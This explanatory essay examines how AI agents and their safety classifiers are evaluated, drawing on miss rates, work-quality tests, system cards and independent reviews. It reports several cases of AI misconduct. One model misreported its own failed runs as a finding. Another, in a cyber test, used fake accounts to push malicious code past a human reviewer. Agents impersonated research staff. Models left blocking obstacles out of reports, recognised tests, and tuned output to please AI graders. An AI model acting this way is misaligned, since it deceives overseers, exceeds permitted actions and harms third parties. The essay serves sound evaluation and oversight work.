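The classifier is good at catching actions that are dangerous whatever the user wanted, such as sending passwords to a stranger, but bad at catching actions that are harmful only because of something the user didn't mention. If it misses 11% of the obvious cases and 81% of the ambiguous ones, its overall miss rate is 18% when one harmful action in ten is ambiguous and 46% when half are. The miss rate measured on a test set therefore depends on the mixture its builders chose, deliberately or not.

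Ji and colleagues therefore say their 81% comes from a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. An office can't tell from either figure how often the classifier would fail there. To find out, it would have to collect real requests from its own staff and count how many leave the limits unstated.

Repeating a test can also change the result. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 overreaching actions three times under the original requests, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A manager who ran the test only once could have reported a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

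### Work that is safe but wrong

A classifier of this kind checks whether an action is authorised and safe, not whether the work is good. If a press officer asks an agent to publish a notice about Mill Street and the agent writes "Mill Road", the classifier has no basis for blocking the notice, because the officer did ask for one. An office that replaced pre-release review with such a classifier would lose its check on facts.

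Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested the quality of the work instead. It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. A score of 100% would mean Epoch was content to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% in October. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

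In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones. None met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An office choosing between them by benchmark score would miss a large difference in how much correction their work needs.

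In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have missed the mistake, which was visible in the records of the runs.

Epoch's result partly depends on how it chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once models can do them, the test will always show that no model passed any task. The removed task is a more useful example for an office than the overall result, because Epoch reduced human work on one narrow task after testing it and kept people on the rest.

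A score of 65% counts faults of style as well as faults of fact, so it is not an error rate. A cluttered chart is less serious than a wrong safety instruction, and the utility would need to count serious errors separately before using such a test to decide what to release unread.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these evaluations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document that sets out its safety tests, describes more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to the summer, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

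Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disagreed over a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to try to manipulate a human reviewer, a real developer, into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

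Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models knew they were being tested. If training is the reason, an organisation can expect the improvement to carry over to real work, but if test awareness is the reason, some of it may disappear as soon as the agent has a real inbox.

An agent is less likely to recognize shadow running as a test because it handles real requests from real people. The dummy email system behind it should also look real, since an address such as "test-recipient" would reveal the test. Recognition probably matters less for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a street name, because they aren't deliberate. Even so, an agent might check its work more thoroughly when it detects a test.

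Tests can also cause harm, as the false murder tip did. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October, agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. They accessed no private data. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. A utility testing what its agent would do with the press list should give the agent a copy in which every address goes to the utility itself.

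### Agents that leave obstacles out

An agent's report on its own work can mislead an evaluator even when the agent does not detect that it is being tested. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that in two of its tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

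If the incident log failed to load and the agent wrote a notice from yesterday's copy, the notice would look normal, and asking the agent whether anything had gone wrong might not reveal the problem. The software that runs the agent should therefore record failed actions itself and show them beside the draft. Tests should include some tasks that the agent cannot complete, because a test that supplies every file can't show whether the agent would conceal a missing one.

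Automated grading makes the problem worse. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Astra 6.2 is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression from early use, not a measurement. Even so, an office that uses an AI judge to score thousands of shadow runs should have a person grade a random sample, and distrust the judge if the person's scores are consistently lower.

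### Developers who grade their own products

Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual approval on every measure tested, but the company ran or arranged those tests itself. None of the tests in the August announcement focused on unstated limits, although outside researchers had shown four months earlier that the classifier did worst on these.

Outside reviewers help only as much as their access allows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. The reviewers, who work for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted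 the review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

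That last finding should worry anyone who reads only published evaluations. The risk is far more extreme than a wrong notice, but METR's point about limited abilities also gives an office reason to retest an agent when it gets a better model or new access.

METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. A company buying an agent is unlikely to get such access, but it can ask the supplier which tests outsiders chose and whether they were free to publish the results.

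### The comparison with real reviewers

Anthropic's best defence is that the classifier replaces people, who are also fallible. The paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, and among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, the manually approved ones did worse. Anthropic said in March that whether missing 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The classifier is a large improvement for someone who has turned off every prompt, but Anthropic conceded that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each request carefully.

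This is true, and critics are wrong to hold a classifier to a standard that no press officer meets. But the comparison with testers used clearly dangerous commands. In ambiguous cases, the decision often depends on a rule that the user knows but hasn't stated. A programmer knows which test files are hers and might refuse to delete a colleague's, but the classifier can't know which are hers unless she says so. Yang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same actions, so their study can't show whether people or the classifier would do better.

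People can find such judgements hard too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 changes proposed in office tasks were authorised. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. But the volunteers were reading about somebody else's work. A person who had made the request herself and read the prompt would presumably be unsure less often.

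The comparison also depends on which real reviewers are the baseline. Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as an "average user" clicking through prompts, and a default has to suit the average user. The results give good reason to send programmers fewer prompts, but little reason to stop the utility's officer from reading five drinking-water notices a month.

The utility could settle this for its own work by giving the classifier and several officers the same 100 requests. Half would contain an obvious danger, such as an email to the entire customer list, or break an unwritten rule that everyone in the office knows. The other half would be harmless, so that the utility could count false alarms. If most of the requests the classifier missed broke unwritten rules, the utility could write those rules down and repeat the test before deciding whose approval to drop.
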